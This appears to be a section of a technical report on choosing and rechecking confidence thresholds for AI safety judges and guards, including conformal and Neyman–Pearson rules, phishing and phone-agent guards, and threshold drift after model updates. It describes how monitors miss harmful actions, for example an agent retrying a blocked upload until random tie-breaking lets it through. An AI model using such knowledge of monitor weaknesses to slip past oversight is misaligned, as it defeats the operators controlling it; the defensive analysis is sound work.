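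An operator who adds a map to a running gate has to choose the threshold again, even if the map improves the Brier score. When Afrin and Shihab learned a Platt map from the other areas and kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the cost of the resulting decisions rose.

### What calibration contributes in COGNIT-Guard

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a guard that checks users' prompts rather than agents' actions and is built around "calibrated" decisions. A small classifier based on word frequencies classifies each prompt first, and the guard uses its result if its confidence is at least 0.70. Otherwise, a 322-million-parameter version of Laya classifies the prompt. Many of the test prompts are legitimate legal questions that mention crimes.

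On 607 new prompts, the Laya model had these results before and after Chen trained it on similar examples:

| Model | ECE | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 13.1 points | 5.9% | 0.980 |
| Laya before training | 5.4 points | 35.7% | 0.827 |
| Laya after training | 1.1 points | 0.4% | 0.997 |

Before training, Laya was better calibrated than the small classifier but raised six times as many false alarms.

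Chen's "calibration" consists of training Laya on labelled examples and choosing the gate's threshold on validation data. The paper doesn't describe a separate map like the ones above. Training raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.997. A strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, so most of the fall in false alarms probably came from a better ranking. Chen doesn't compare the trained model with and without a map, so we can't tell from the results what a map would add.

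The gate compares the threshold with the confidence of the small classifier, which has the 13.1-point error, rather than with Laya's well-calibrated confidence. In an offline test on 635 prompts, a threshold of 0.70 produced six false alarms among 238 harmless prompts, and 0.80 produced none. Chen reports no false alarms in a live test at 0.70, but that test had only 48 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 6%.

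The low false-positive rate didn't carry over to other content. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, the trained Laya model flagged 27.0% of the harmless ones, slightly more than before training. Adding 458 general examples to the training data reduced the rate to 19.8%, still far above the 0.4% on legal and compliance questions.

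## Setting the threshold from a limit on false alarms

To cap false alarms, an operator can run the judge on benign actions and set τ above the confidence scores of nearly all its mistaken flags. This doesn't require turning the judge's confidence into a probability. Each judge configuration gets its own τ, chosen to meet the same limit.

### From benign actions to a threshold

The operator starts with the benign actions that the rules allow and runs the judge on each one, using the same prompt and settings as in the live guard. If the judge's verdict is stricter than allow, the action's score is the confidence the judge states. If the verdict is allow, the score is zero, whatever the confidence, because an allow can't raise an alarm. If the call fails, the score is higher than any threshold, because the guard holds the action for review whatever τ is.

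The operator then chooses k, the number of benign cases that may still cause a false alarm:

```
choose_threshold(benign, dangerous, k):   # all allowed by the rules
    for each action in benign:
        verdict, confidence = ask_judge(action)
        score = confidence if verdict is stricter than ALLOW, else 0
    τ = lowest value above zero that at most k of the scores reach
    r = share of dangerous actions that the judge raises to
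        REVIEW or BLOCK with confidence >= τ
    if r is too small:
        reject this judge
    return τ
```

The last step is needed because a limit on false alarms doesn't limit misses. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes the same gap in its own detector's guarantee. Before looking at the results, the operator should decide how large r must be. If the rules miss 6% of dangerous actions and the operator wants a total FNR of 2%, the judge has to recover at least two-thirds of those missed actions. If the judge recovers too few, lowering τ would break the limit on false alarms, so the operator needs a better judge, more context for the judge, or a higher limit.

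Yang's results suggest that this procedure would treat two judges differently. The rules allowed 184 benign actions in the 630 set. Sonnet flagged at most about two of these, and GPT-5.5 flagged at least 33. At those rates, a reference set of 500 would contain about five mistaken flags from Sonnet and 90 from GPT-5.5. With k at four, the procedure would barely filter Sonnet's flags but would discard all except the most confident of GPT-5.5's. Nobody has run the procedure on AgentTrust's gate, so the number of thefts GPT-5.5 would still catch is unknown.

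### Five cases, four or one

Suppose the operator has 500 benign cases and wants an added false-positive rate of at most 1%. The operator can choose k in three common ways.

The *plain quantile* takes the limit literally. Since 1% of 500 is five, at most five benign cases may reach τ.

The *conformal* rule gives each new action a p-value based on its rank among the n benign scores. For an action with score s:

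**p = (1 + number of benign scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)**

The gate accepts a flag if its p-value, p, is at most 1%. With 500 benign cases, p is (1 + k)/501, where k is the number of those cases that score at least as high as the action, so k can be at most four. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a benign action, not the probability that the action is safe.

This works if the 500 benign actions and one new benign action are *exchangeable*, which means that the order in which they arrived carries no information. The new action is then equally likely to have any rank from first to 501st. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, and the chance of that is 5/501, just under 1%. Under the plain quantile, it causes a false alarm if it ranks in the top six, and the chance rises to 6/501, about 1.2%.

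That 1% is an average over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and if it is unrepresentative, τ can be too low for as long as it is in use. The *Neyman–Pearson* rule of Tong and colleagues limits the chance of this.

Let t be the score that exactly 1% of all benign actions reach. The true rate exceeds 1% only if τ is below t, and τ is below t only if k or fewer of the 500 benign scores reach t. The number that reach t follows a binomial distribution with a mean of five, so:

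**P(true rate > α) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(n − j)**

With n = 500 and α = 1%, this is 0.7% for k = 0, 4.0% for k = 1 and 12.3% for k = 2. An operator who wants 95% confidence can therefore permit one case. Here is how the three rules compare:

| Rule | Benign cases that may reach τ | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 5 | 1.2% | 62% |
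| Conformal | 4 | 1.0% | 44% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 1 | 0.4% | 4% |

These figures are exact if no two scores are equal. Ties can only lower them.

The true rate has a 44% chance of exceeding the limit, but the excess is usually small. With four cases above τ, the true rate is below 1.8% with 95% confidence. The conformal rule is reasonable for an operator who sets many thresholds and cares about the total number of interruptions. The Neyman–Pearson rule suits an operator who has promised a particular team that the rate will stay below 1%, but it sets the threshold for a rate of 0.4%, so the guard loses some correct flags. Using more benign cases reduces this loss. With 5,000 of them, the three rules permit 50, 49 and 38 above τ.

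Yang's 184 cases would be too few for the Neyman–Pearson rule at a 1% limit, and the conformal rule would require τ to be higher than all of their scores.

An operator who tries several judges on the same benign cases and keeps the best is more likely to choose a threshold that looks good only by luck. With four judges, dividing the 5% risk by four restores the guarantee. Each judge must then meet a 1.25% risk, which leaves k at zero.

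If the judge gives only a few distinct scores, the choice of rule may not matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 benign actions, 20 of the mistaken flags had a confidence of exactly 0.95 and four were higher. The three rules would permit ten, nine and four false alarms. Including the 20 flags at 0.95 would bring the total to 24, which is over all three limits, so each rule puts τ just above 0.95 and leaves four false alarms.

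### ConformalGuard's test on email

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the conformal rule on models that screen email. The test involved no agent actions and no fixed rules beneath the models, and its two large models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are older than the Claude and GPT judges in Yang's test. But the arithmetic is the same as for a gate, and the experiment shows how the rule works on real confidence scores.

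The data were 39,935 emails from four public collections, including phishing emails caught in decoy inboxes and business email from Enron. The researchers set aside 2,000 legitimate emails for the conformal rule and another 7,991 emails for testing, of which 3,911 were legitimate and 4,080 were phishing or spam. Across all four collections, only 29% of the unwanted emails were phishing.

Three models scored each email from 0 to 1. BERT, a much smaller language model than the other two, had been trained on 26,202 of the emails and produced 1,176 distinct scores. Claude and GPT-4o had only a prompt asking how likely the email was to be phishing. Claude produced 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o produced 10, and neither gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7.

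The researchers tried four ways to reach a false positive rate of 1%. In three, they chose a threshold on separate validation emails, using raw scores, scores after temperature scaling, or scores after isotonic regression. In the fourth, they applied the conformal rule to the 2,000 legitimate emails. For Claude and GPT-4o, neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression changed the results, because so many scores were tied. Recall is the share of phishing and spam that the model caught.

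| Model | Threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw, from validation emails | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Raw, from validation emails | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Raw, from validation emails | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

With Claude, the conformal rule avoided about 125 false alarms but missed about 250 more unwanted emails. With GPT-4o, the only thresholds available were near 0.1% and 1.5%, because no score lay between them. Using the stricter one meant missing more than a third of the unwanted emails that would otherwise have been caught. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this use.

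With 2,000 emails, the conformal rule permits 19 false alarms and the plain quantile permits 20, so the conformal correction can't explain the drop in Claude's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%. Bad luck is also an implausible explanation for the 4.0%, because a threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and a 1% limit permits only 17. The validation method may have put the threshold on a tied score and then flagged every email with that score, or the validation emails may have differed in some way.

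A plain quantile on the same 2,000 emails would have given Claude the same threshold as the conformal rule. Claude's conformal results are identical at the 1% and 5% limits, so the next looser threshold was too loose even for 5%. The experiment is therefore good evidence for counting ties correctly on a clean set of benign cases, but it provides little evidence that the conformal rule is better than a quantile.

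The BERT result needs similar caution. Bista and colleagues calculate that in a mailbox with 2% unwanted email, the conformal rule would reduce false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. But the raw threshold already met the 1% limit. The reduction comes from a slightly stricter threshold, which the operator could also have got by setting a lower limit.

### Getting more out of coarse scores

Averaging scores from several runs can break ties. Bista and colleagues turned on random sampling in GPT-4o and scored every email three times. The averaged scores took 105 distinct values, and the conformal rule then reached 73.2% recall at an FPR of 0.5%.

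The paper compares the averaged scores with those from a single random run, which had 33 distinct scores and a recall of 28.5%. For an operator, GPT-4o's original scores are a fairer baseline, with a recall of 56.4%. Averaging raised recall by 17 percentage points over that baseline, but it cost three times as much and used more of the permitted false alarms. The single random run did worse than the original scores despite having three times as many distinct values, so a finer scale doesn't help if the extra detail is noise.

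The researchers also tried breaking ties at random. This raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% with an average FPR of 1.1%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw. That would be a weakness in a guard for agents, because an agent could repeat a blocked upload until it passed.

Bista and colleagues repeated the BERT test with smaller sets of legitimate emails to see how many the rule needs. The average FPR was 0.6% at every size, but the standard deviation between sets fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000 emails and suggest that people review everything until the operator has collected that many. The binomial formula supports their caution, because with 100 cases the true rate still has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%, even though the conformal rule allows none of them to reach the threshold.

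ConformalGuard also uses p-values to choose between responses, which would be useful in a guard with several verdicts. It lets an email through if the p-value is above 10%, sends it to an analyst if the p-value is between 1% and 10%, and can block it automatically only if the p-value is 0.5% or below. An operator of a hybrid guard could similarly require a p-value of at most 1% for a review and at most 0.5% for a block. With 500 benign cases, the judge could then hold an action for review if at most four of those cases scored at least as high as the action, and block it if at most one did.

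### When live traffic differs from the reference set

All three rules assume that future benign actions resemble the ones in the reference set. Bista and colleagues broke this assumption on purpose by calibrating on legitimate email from one source and testing on another. BERT's FPR rose to 2.1% when they calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's FPR rose to 1.7% when they calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron. Claude's FPR stayed below 1% in both tests.

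A larger reference set doesn't help with this problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several safety monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With that many messages, sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points. On another collection, LMSYS-Chat, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. Lowering the rate to 1% on LMSYS-Chat required much stricter thresholds, which raised the number of harmful requests one monitor missed from 162 to 270 out of 344.

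The change can be far larger. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* reports false-alarm rates of 7.8% and 35.9% on new replies. If those replies had been like the 192 used to set each threshold, the true rates would have been below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The stricter threshold also reduced catches from 11 of 19 to one of 19 for one of the two models. Both the request templates and the source formats had changed, so the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

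Even when the reference set comes from the deployment's own traffic, the operator of a gate should check the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of work. A threshold that keeps the overall rate at 1% may flag 0.2% of harmless file edits and 6% of harmless database exports.

### Limits on other kinds of loss

The conformal rule treats every false alarm as equally bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Let Lᵢ(τ) be the loss on case i and B the largest possible loss. The operator takes the lowest τ for which:

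**(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

The added B is the loss on the next action in the worst case. The expected loss on that action is then at most α, again averaged over possible reference sets. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, this is the same as the conformal rule, and with α at 1%, a reference set of 500 cases allows at most four false alarms.

An operator could instead count a wrong block as 1 and a wrong warning as 0.2. The total loss on 500 cases may be at most 4.01, which allows four wrong blocks or 20 wrong warnings. The operator can also use the method to limit misses, by testing the judge on dangerous actions and choosing the highest τ that keeps the loss low enough. With 50 dangerous cases and a limit of 10%, the judge may miss at most four.

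In one of the paper's tests, the researchers set a threshold for a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of the affected pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The average met the guarantee, but many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

The guarantee fails if the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter. The share of accepted flags that are false alarms can do this, because raising τ may remove two correct flags and leave a false one. In the worst case, the true loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One repair is to replace each case's loss at a given threshold with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes this method and a related one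 that adjusts the average loss instead. The repair restores the guarantee, but it can make the threshold stricter than necessary if the loss goes up and down a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one case doesn't change the chosen threshold in a way that matters. A loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter guarantees stability, but a procedure can be stable without one.

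### Testing each threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes the restriction on the loss and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tries to reject the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit.

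Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. If the operator tests 100 candidates and divides the 5% risk equally among them, each needs a p-value of 0.05% or less to pass. With 500 benign cases and a 1% limit on false alarms, even a threshold that raises none has a p-value of 0.7%, so every candidate fails.

The paper's better method tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5%. With the same 500 cases, thresholds with no false alarms pass with a p-value of 0.7%, those with one pass at 4.0%, and the first with two fails at 12.3%. The operator can therefore allow one false alarm in the 500 cases, the same number as under the Neyman–Pearson rule. Learn then Test adds nothing for a simple cap on false alarms, but it is useful for more complicated targets.

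One such target caps both false alarms and misses. The order of the scan matters here, because the strictest thresholds miss nearly everything, so a scan that began with them would exceed the cap on misses and stop at once. The paper's multi-start version begins at several thresholds and divides the 5% among them.

The formula for the p-value also matters when the limit is small. The 4.0% above comes from the exact binomial distribution. Learn then Test recommends a more general formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. For one false alarm in 500 it gives 9.0%, so the operator could not permit even one. *Local Sparsity* gives a still looser bound for the plain quantile, which adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the target, where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 500 cases and δ at 5%, this bounds the true rate at 7.1%, while the exact calculation gives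 2.1%. False alarms are yes-or-no events, so an operator should use the binomial.

### Sessions instead of actions

Actions from one session tend to resemble each other, which weakens every guarantee above. *ThinkJev* (2026) deals with a similar problem when it uses Learn then Test to decide when a model may act on its quick first answer. It counts variants of one question template as a single case and scales the number of errors to match. An operator could likewise count each session as a single case. A set of 500 actions from 60 sessions would then be large enough to support a limit of 5% but far too small for 1%.

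Another solution is to set the limit per session. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for text that a model is still writing. Their monitor scores the text at each step and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. A safe text counts as one false alarm if the monitor flags it at any step.

A gate's operator can score each benign session by the highest confidence among its escalations, then apply the conformal or Neyman–Pearson rule to these scores. With 500 benign sessions and a limit of 5%, the conformal rule permits alarms in 24 sessions and the Neyman–Pearson rule in 16. A limit set this way accounts for session length, provided the benign sessions are typical.

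Schirmer and colleagues compared conformal risk control with a stricter threshold based on the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. They tested both on step-by-step mathematics answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and on two collections of harmful exchanges. Each threshold kept false alarms within its own guarantee, and conformal risk control caught more errors in the mathematics answers. Both thresholds also did about as well as a more complicated monitor that models the scores separately at each step, and they raised correct alarms earlier. On mathematics, the alarm came about halfway through a wrong answer.

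The quality of the score mattered more than the method. On one collection of harmful exchanges, a model trained for that exact task caught nearly all the unsafe cases, while on the other, Llama Guard, a general safety model, caught fewer than 80%. On Mistral's mathematics answers, with about 30% false alarms allowed, a specialised checking model caught over 90% of the wrong answers, and using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. These limits are much looser than an operator would accept for a gate, so the comparison is weak evidence of performance at a 1% limit.

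### Capping harm in phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) caps harmful actions instead of false alarms. It guards an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the guard runs the action if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent think again.

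The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the guard runs it, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold that keeps the average loss within a set limit. In one test, Feng and colleagues used 1,075 cases and a limit of 5%, which allows up to 52 harmful actions to run.

The budget is a percentage of all proposed actions, including those that the guard stops. If the guard allows only half of the proposed actions, then under a 1% budget, harmful ones could make up 2% of those the agent carries out by itself. The budget therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of these actions are harmful, although Feng and colleagues write that it does.

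The strictness of such a cap also depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that lets every action run already meets a 1% cap. An operator of a hybrid guard would do better to cap the share of dangerous actions that the guard misses, since this share doesn't change with the number of dangerous actions.

Capping harm does not limit false alarms, and CORA's false alarm rate varied widely. It intervened wrongly at a rate of 0.42% on 150 harmless tasks that the researchers wrote, and 19.2% on a matching set of 150 harmful tasks. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones. One of the alternatives, a general model acting as a critic, caught 29% of the unsafe cases and flagged 10% of the safe ones.

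Feng and colleagues also report that none of five fixed thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, did as well as the one chosen by conformal risk control. The chosen threshold is also a fixed number and would give identical results if picked by hand, so the method's advantage is that it finds the number from data.

### When no useful threshold exists

Some targets cannot be met with any threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies models that extract names from text, answer factual questions and do similar tasks. The system keeps high-confidence outputs and withholds the rest. The goal is for at most a share α of the kept outputs to be wrong.

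Suppose a share μ of all outputs is wrong, μ is larger than α, and the system keeps a share p. The kept outputs can contain errors amounting to at most αp, and the withheld ones to at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, which rearranges to:

**share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)**

A model that is wrong 24% of the time has to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% error target. This minimum assumes a perfect ranking, where every withheld output is wrong. Real confidence scores rank outputs imperfectly, so the model has to withhold more.

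Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets of up to 20%. The method that uses the simple Hoeffding bound certified a threshold in only 51 of them, and the best method did so in 80. In the main test, the certified thresholds always kept the error rate within the target on new data from the same source. But when Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

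The formula shows why an operator of a hybrid guard shouldn't start from a target for the share of alarms that are real. In live traffic with few attacks, 99% of the judge's flags could be false alarms. The gate would then have to discard at least 98% of the judge's flags to make half of the remaining alarms real.

A limit on the added false-positive rate avoids this impossibility, because a gate can always meet it by discarding every flag.

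## Checking and re-setting the threshold after the judge changes

An operator chooses τ for one judge configuration and one set of rules. If either changes, the false-positive rate (FPR) can shift without an error message, even if τ stays the same. The usual fix is to run the stored benign actions through the new judge and choose τ again, which takes one batch of judge calls and no new labels.

### Which changes call for a check

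| Change | What can move | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, provider or host | Which actions the judge flags, and with what confidence | Score the whole reference set again |
| Prompt, or the context the judge receives | The same | The same |
| Reasoning effort, temperature or confidence format | Mostly the confidences | The same |
| Rule set | Which actions reach the gate, and how much of the cap the rules use | Filter the reference set again and recompute the judge's budget |

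Changes to the rules are easy to overlook because the judge stays the same. Suppose a change raises the rules' own FPR from 2.13% to 2.5%. Under a 3% cap, the judge's budget then falls from 0.89% to 0.51%, so τ may have to rise. Checking this takes little compute, because the operator can reuse the judge's old scores and only needs new ones for actions that the rules previously flagged but now allow. If the judge's prompt includes the rules' decision, though, the operator has to rescore the whole set.

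Reasoning settings can change without anyone editing them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), reasoning effort defaulted to medium in GPT-5, none in GPT-5.1 and medium again in GPT-5.5. An operator who left the setting blank and moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 therefore switched reasoning off.

Some settings stop working after an upgrade. GPT-6 Astra accepts neither a custom temperature nor a reasoning effort of "none", and it returns no log-probabilities. A gate that gets its confidence from log-probabilities would need a different signal to use Astra.

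### Can a hosted model change under the same name?

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that providers had not announced. For more than four months they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each is one model on one provider's servers) and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

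Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, but Microsoft's Azure showed two on four endpoints, one of them serving GPT-4o. An operator should therefore treat the host as part of the judge configuration. The OpenAI data cover just 6.9 endpoint-years, so they are still compatible with a rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

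No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 shifts in output it detected was probably a superficial change in how the provider decoded tokens. Some of these shifts may therefore never have changed a judge's verdicts.

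Providers let customers pin a version, but they promise different things:

- **Anthropic** keeps the weights and configuration of each model ID fixed, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. That includes undated names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`. Short aliases for older models, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, point to the newest dated version. Request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under any name, and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.
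- **OpenAI** offers snapshots that fix a version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one, and its name has no date. Aliases such as `chat-latest` move often. OpenAI also fixes bugs under an unchanged name. In September 2026 it repaired the image encoding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. That would matter for a judge that reads an agent's screenshots.
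- **Google** makes a weaker promise. Google writes that stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it gives two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" name to a new version.

Even requests for a dated model version can be sent to a different version. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported requesting the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and finding the May preview named in the response data. A reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, confirms that Google later redirected the May preview too. Google treats previews as less permanent than stable models. An operator who logged the version named in each response would have noticed the switch.

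Pinning the judge to one model version also only postpones the problem. OpenAI will shut down the November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, so any gate that uses it will need a new judge by then.

Operators can check for unannounced changes to the judge themselves. Chauvin and colleagues' test compares the average log-probability of each possible first token in two batches of replies. In experiments on small open models, it could detect one step of extra training. Hourly sampling would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) describes an alternative that compares samples of the model's text.

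Both tests detect changes in the model's output rather than in the false-alarm rate. An operator with a benign reference set can check that rate more directly by running part of the set through the judge every week and counting the flags that pass the gate. The weekly count also covers changes in prompts and settings that a probe with the letter "x" would miss.

### A 1% threshold after 18 updates

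*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* provides the best evidence on what an update does to a fixed threshold. The study tested linear probes, which are small classifiers that score how harmful a prompt looks by taking a weighted sum of a language model's internal values.

Shire and Kim trained each probe on one model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated one without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of the tests with a second set of prompts, for 18 test cells in total. To reduce the effect of chance, they randomly split the benign prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

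| Update | Cells | FPR at least doubled | FPR at least halved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to its instruction-trained version | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Base model to a newer base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction-trained model to a newer version | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One stage of post-training | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In the worst case, switching from Mistral-7B to its instruction-trained version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, so an operator monitoring it would not have noticed the problem.

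The third row is closest to what happens when an operator upgrades a judge, and its results went in both directions. From Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. From Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, the FPR slightly more than doubled, though the newer version also adds default text to the prompt, which may explain part of the rise.

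Four cells are too few to estimate how often an upgrade breaks a threshold. The first two rows probably overstate the danger, since few operators would replace a base model with an instruction-trained one under the same guard. Shire and Kim also gave the instruction-trained models in those rows text without the usual chat formatting, so the rows differ in more than the kind of update.

The overall FPR can change little while false alarms on difficult cases rise sharply. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the overall FPR rose by only 17%, but the same probe with the same threshold raised 2.2 times as many false alarms on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous. A gate's operator would want to count false alarms separately for harmless actions that resemble attacks, such as legitimate uploads of secrets to a company vault.

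Even brief training can move a threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on safety data. With the clean safety dataset, the threshold's average error (on a logarithmic scale) was about 5.5 times as large as with the general one and was already at its largest after 25 training steps. Each result comes from a single training run, but the finding suggests that checking the threshold is as important after a provider's quick safety patch as after a switch to a new model.

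### Why the rate moves when the ranking doesn't

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If the old scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the new ones have μ₁ and σ₁, their *two-moment model* turns each old score x into:

**x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀**

The model then counts how many of the converted scores reach the old threshold.

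If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 1% of them reach is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 3.4% of benign cases reach it. If the scores of attacks rise by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change. With the same shift and a standard deviation 20% larger, the FPR is 6.4%.

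A shift raises the rate by a larger factor when the limit is stricter. The same half-step shift multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by almost five. The study fits this pattern, since the rate at least doubled in five cells at a 5% target and in ten at a 1% target.

Shire and Kim registered their predictions before testing the two-moment model, and the results supported it. Across 63 combinations of update and model layer, it predicted the change in the FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. For the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly changed, that share was 77%, against 41% for a model that used only the change in the mean. But the two-moment model takes its new mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose FPR it predicts, so it can be used to explain a change that has already happened but not to forecast one.

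### A check that needs no new labels

To turn this into a check, Shire and Kim took the means and standard deviations from the stored benign prompts and estimated the change on different ones. With Φ̄(z) as the share of a normal distribution above z, and T as the threshold, the estimated ratio of the new FPR to the old is:

**G = Φ̄((T − μ₁) / σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀) / σ₀)**

The check raises an alert if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table compares it with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update and layer. "Damaged" means the true FPR at least doubled or fell by at least half.

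| Check | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks for any difference between two distributions. It raised an alert for almost half of the harmless updates, and an operator who used a general change detector on a judge could expect a similar rate of false alarms.

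About two-thirds of the 156 cases were damaged, which is probably a far higher share than an operator would see. If only one update in ten did damage, half of G's alerts would be false at the same rates. A false alert adds little work, because the operator has already scored the reference set and only has to recompute τ.

For a gate like AgentTrust's, the simple count is the better choice. G assumes that benign scores are roughly normally distributed, but the judge allows most benign actions, which gives them a score of zero. In the earlier example, the judge mistakenly flagged 30 of 1,000 benign actions, 24 of them with scores of 0.95 or above. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one action in 100 million above 0.95.

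The operator can keep the limit k from the original choice of τ and choose a new threshold whenever the number of flags exceeds k, rather than after any rise. Even a doubling from four flags to eight among 500 actions could easily be chance. A sudden fall to zero is also worth investigating, because the judge may have become less confident in everything, including thefts.

### Choosing the threshold again

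Resetting the threshold means applying the original rule to the updated judge's scores on the stored benign actions. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cells of the table's first two rows, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Those figures are averages over many random divisions of the data, and a single new threshold is less accurate. When exactly ten of 1,000 benign cases reach the threshold, the 95% range for the true FPR is about 0.5% to 1.7%. Shire and Kim used a plain quantile, so an operator who wants a guarantee needs one of the stricter rules from the previous section.

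Re-setting the threshold restores the FPR but not always the share of attacks caught. In the worst Mistral cell, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79% with the old threshold, because it was flagging so many prompts of all kinds, and 35% with the new one. On the second set of prompts, the share fell from 71% to 63%. In the other seven cells, it stayed close to its old value or rose. The operator therefore has to rerun the stored dangerous cases too.

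Shire and Kim also tried to translate the new model's internal states back into the old model's format so that the old threshold could be kept. With the simpler of two translation methods, the FPR still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. The operator of a hosted judge couldn't use this approach because it requires access to the model's internals.

The stored cases have to resemble current traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 curated benign prompts, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, and then measured the rate on real users' prompts. It exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. One detector's rate ranged from 12% to 27%, although chance alone would rarely have pushed it above 9%. Resetting the threshold on the same curated prompts after every update would repeat the error. Harmful cases in the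 reference set can also spoil the new threshold, so the operator has to control who can add to the set.

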